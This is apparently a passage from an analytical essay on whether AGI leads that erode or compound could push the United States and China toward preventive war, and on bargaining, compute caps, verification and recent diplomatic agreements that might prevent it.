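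Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the different ways of preventing it would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

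The simplified model supports their ranking, but sometimes only narrowly. Suppose that before AGI the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning a fight, and that a monopoly on AGI raises this chance until the laggard has AGI too. The laggard would fight to prevent the monopoly if the gain in the leader's chance of winning were above 0.089. The leader would fight to keep the monopoly if the gain were above 0.04, because having it would already have made the leader harder to compensate. Between those figures, only the leader has a motive to attack. If the two sides start out even, the thresholds are 0.067 and 0.06, so the difference almost disappears. If the gain is 0.2, both sides have a motive in either case.

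How long each side expects the monopoly to last matters more. A laggard that expects to get AGI soon after the leader does has less reason to fight beforehand, while the monopolist faces a lasting loss. If the monopoly would last without being defended, only the laggard has a motive to fight. The finding therefore fits a monopoly that will erode unless the leader attacks better than it fits a lead that compounds by itself.

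In the model, war occurs whenever the condition holds, so the model cannot show that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The low estimate is a judgment based on scenarios. Patell and Guest place that estimate at one end of a wide range of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the other.

### Bargaining over power itself

In the models so far, two sides divide a prize while power shifts on its own. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why the rising side does not offer to give up some of its future strength. In his model, each offer specifies a share of a territory and a share of the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. If the two sides can trade these resources freely, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. The declining side doesn't have to trust the rising side, because the rising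 side will no longer have the strength to demand more.

The laggard whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.3 to 0.1 will fight even if the leader offers it this year's whole prize. But if the leader also accepts a limit that keeps the laggard's chance at 0.22, the laggard does slightly better under peace than by fighting. The leader gives up part of its advantage but still gets about 7.9 in total, compared with 6 from a war.

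Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a larger economy and was building a fleet "second to none". They signed limits on their navies with Japan, France and Italy. Complying meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The United States accepted limits while it was rising, as the leader would have to under a compounding lead. But Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so the limits held only as long as all the main parties wanted them.

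The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and four other countries founded in 1951, put two industries essential for war under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. The authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but it would have noticed early if a member had begun to arm. Germany's economy could therefore keep growing without frightening France, which makes the Community a better precedent for AI than a treaty meant to stop growth. The Community also had economic aims, so it doesn't show that fear of a shift in power alone would have produced an agreement.

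Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they appear, because states often hold back before a rival objects. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because restraint that nobody negotiated leaves little evidence.

### When bargaining over power fails

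The result depends on countries being able to trade power separately from wealth. A battleship is useful mainly in war, but the same chips can run a business, a laboratory or a military planning system. If the same assets make a country both rich and strong, the rising side may have to give up too much income to reassure its rival. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would reduce its economic growth just to calm its neighbours.

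Some capabilities also can't be divided into small concessions. A state about to acquire its first nuclear weapon can either keep it or give it up. Keeping it may provoke an attack, and giving it up may leave the state vulnerable to its rival. Many small improvements in AI would be easier to bargain over than a single system that suddenly made a disarming strike possible.

Bargaining can also fail if the rising side cares less about the future than its rival does. A rising side expects to recover concessions later, but it will make large ones now only if it is patient. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. An American lead over China that compounds would create this pair, while one that erodes would reverse the roles. But as Chadefaux acknowledges, nobody can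 directly observe how much a government values the future, so this is a weak reason to expect either outcome.

An agreement can also be harder to reach or keep when more than two countries are developing AI. If the United States and China limited their own AI while a third country kept developing its own, they might both lose ground to it.

### Can governments cap AI and check that the cap holds?

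*Cap.* A treaty can count chips more easily than ideas. Chadefaux argues that knowledge, training and other intangible strengths matter mainly in combination with material ones, so limits on the material ones can still control power. One formula he suggests is

power = *M*<sup>*a*</sup>*I*<sup>1−*a*</sup>,

where *M* stands for material resources, *I* for intangible ones, and *a* for how much the material ones matter. If *M* is computing power, *I* is the efficiency of algorithms and *a* is one half, a threefold improvement in algorithms cancels out a cut in computing power to a third. At the estimated rate of a threefold improvement a year, governments would have to cut the permitted computing power by two-thirds every year just to keep capability constant.

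A fixed cap on chips therefore works best when a lead is eroding because the laggard is buying or building more chips. It does much less to stop a lead that compounds through better software, so the parties would have to keep tightening the cap or limit research too.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring chips outside the agreement, finding any chips that escape control, and keeping controlled chips from escaping. As dangerous systems need less computing power, more people can build them and all three tasks become harder. The paper calls the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

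*Verification.* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence altogether. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its initial governing council. Each would also check compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on a neutral inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise holds that verification can make cooperation possible between countries that deeply distrust each other, but it assumes the major powers already want an agreement. Verification can show that a rising side is keeping its promise, though it cannot make that side want to give up its advantage.

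*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last. In the model, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead would suggest, because the follower gains less from copying as the gap closes. Cooperation remains possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating.

The difficulty increases with time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Suppose a secret project started today needs 12 months to pass the permitted level. If available computing power doubles every year and the work speeds up in proportion, the same project would need six months if it started a year from now and three if it started a year later, so inspectors would have less time to find it. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If both sides also do verified safety research, it can last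 until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that a pause without a limit on computing power would last only a few years.

Better verification could also undermine a deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, finds that verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. That instability is worse under a compounding lead, because a laggard that sees its rival pulling away cannot expect to catch up later.

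The leader could divide its advantage with the laggard by giving it access to its AI, which the leader can later withdraw, or a copy of a model, which it cannot take back. But the copy loses its value if the leader keeps improving. If capability doubles every month, the copy is half as capable as the leader's best system after one month and less than a tenth as capable after four. A single transfer could make the two sides equal briefly, but lasting equality would require continued sharing or a cap.

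### Does a shared danger bring the sides together?

If racing makes a loss of control more likely, both sides have a reason to slow down whoever is ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. One country builds AGI first, and the other gets a smaller benefit from adopting it later. Countries have more reason to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

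Their model has no shift in power between the countries, but the trajectory affects the size of the first mover's advantage. Suppose being first is worth 10, and being second is worth 8 if the second country soon catches up but only 1 if it never does. The advantage of being first is then 2 if the second country catches up and 9 if it doesn't. A risk with an expected loss of 3 would outweigh an advantage of 2 but not one of 9. So a compounding lead makes cooperation harder even before either country has pulled ahead.

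Root also found that a shared danger could create conditions for cooperation. The model starts from a single round in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first made the rivalry worse, but adding cumulative risks such as misuse or loss of control could make limits on the spread of AGI attractive to both countries.

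*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, on the contrary, that the size of the danger has no effect on whether a country deploys AGI or waits. If a country expects its rival to deploy anyway, and a disaster would harm both equally whoever caused it, then by waiting it would face the same danger and lose the prize. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but an agreement would change both countries' choices at once. A shared danger therefore makes an agreement more valuable, but it doesn't make a promise to keep that agreement more reliable.

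### What if AI makes the prize much larger?

A growing prize makes war more likely in the simplified model, because today's concessions are small compared with tomorrow's stakes. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and *G* in every later year. The declining side then fights if

δ*G*(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>) > (1 − δ)(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>).

If *G* is 10, the shift needed for war drops to a tenth of its earlier size. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning fights to prevent that chance from falling by more than about 0.0044, and a laggard with a 0.3 chance fights to prevent a fall of more than about 0.0089. Weaker laggards also have a reason to fight, because a laggard now accepts any decline only if its chance of winning is about 0.11 or less, down from 0.2.

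Patell and Guest raise a similar problem with promises. A sum of money that would seriously punish a broken promise today might look trivial after massive economic growth.

The engineer Eric Drexler was more hopeful in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He argued that if AI makes vastly more resources available, each side can get most of what it wants from a share of them, and trying to take everything adds risk for little gain.

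This works if a side values extra wealth less the more it already has. If it values the tenfold prize only twice as much as today's, *G* is effectively 2, and the thresholds fall by half instead of nine-tenths. Even this overstates the danger, because such a side also prefers a safe share of the prize to a gamble for all of it.

For a larger example, suppose the whole prize would make its owner 1,000 times as rich, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The whole prize is then worth about ten doublings, and half of it about nine. If losing a war would leave each side as rich as it is now, a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning expects about seven doublings from fighting, which it could also get from 13% of the prize. A laggard with a 0.3 chance expects about three, which it could get from less than 1%. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful division to war as long as the leader gets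 more than about 13% of the prize and the laggard gets at least 1%.

The commitment problem remains. If the laggard's chance falls to 0.1, the threat of war will get the laggard only about one doubling, so it still has a reason to fight now. But a leader that promised the laggard 1% of the prize would lose only about one-seventieth of a doubling by keeping the promise. Even a small risk of retaliation or lost trade would outweigh the gain from breaking it. Drexler's argument is therefore most useful under a compounding lead, where the leader's promise is the one in doubt.

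But it applies better to wealth than to security. A government that fears for its survival may not be satisfied with being a hundred times richer if its rival can overthrow it at any time. A leader willing to share its wealth may still refuse to share military power.

A war could also destroy the growth. Suppose a war this year would keep the prize at 1 for good, while peace would raise it to 10 from next year and a later war could not undo this. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning would then accept a fall to about 0.16, and a laggard with a 0.3 chance would accept a fall to about 0.11. If a later war would destroy the growth too, the rising side could use that threat to keep most of the gains, and the thresholds would return to 0.044 and 0.089. Either way, a destructive war is less tempting than the tenfold prize alone would make it. The risk of losing the growth would not deter a limited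 cyberattack that spared most of it.

### Which trajectory do proposals for using a lead assume?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed a compounding lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated research to make even a short lead decisive. Patell and Guest count him among those who have claimed that powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would not interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on the technology's spread.

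By then China would have few alternatives to accepting, but also little power to enforce the terms. The more dangerous period would come earlier, when China could see that it was going to lose and could still act to stop it. An offer made only after the outcome is clear does nothing to prevent an attack during that period.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, partly by limiting its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped it could turn a lead that might erode into a lasting one.

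A laggard that expected to catch up would give up future equality under such a plan, so it would demand more than one that was falling behind anyway. Sharing economic benefits might be enough if the laggard cared mainly about wealth, but not if it feared the coalition's military superiority.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. A leader can slow down on either trajectory, but what it gives up depends on which one it is on. If its lead would otherwise compound, it gives up a growing advantage, which is the concession the laggard most wants. If its lead is already eroding and it slows down alone, the laggard catches up sooner, though Gan's model suggests that catching up would take longer than the initial gap implies.

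Export controls, costly self-restraint and transfers made in advance could also change the incentives of either side.

### What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but have announced no limits on how powerful it may become. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to both governments' accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

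Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

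Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) recounts that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, saying the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Asked what minimal safeguards on AI would involve, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

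These arrangements don't depend on whether a lead erodes or compounds. An incident channel can help prevent a war that starts with an accident or a false alarm, whichever side is gaining. But it does nothing about a shift in power that both sides understand correctly. Requiring a human decision before a major attack doesn't help with that either, because a preventive war would normally be a human decision.

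Meanwhile, both governments are trying to improve their positions. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy, as it tried to develop its own.

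China has some leverage of its own. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. China would lose much of this leverage if the United States found other suppliers. A laggard that expects to fall further behind therefore has a reason to trade such leverage early for lasting terms.

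Days before a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for December, the senior Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China", but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Such reassurance does not limit what a stronger United States could demand later.

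Uncertainty about the trajectory may make binding limits easier to agree on. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning is 0.3 today and is equally likely to rise to 0.5 or fall to 0.1. Its war value would become either 0.4 or zero, which averages to today's 0.2. The leader's average would also stay at 0.6. Neither side would therefore expect to lose bargaining power by accepting a cap that froze the balance, and both would avoid the expense and danger of racing. But once either side became confident that it was gaining, it would have a reason to refuse.
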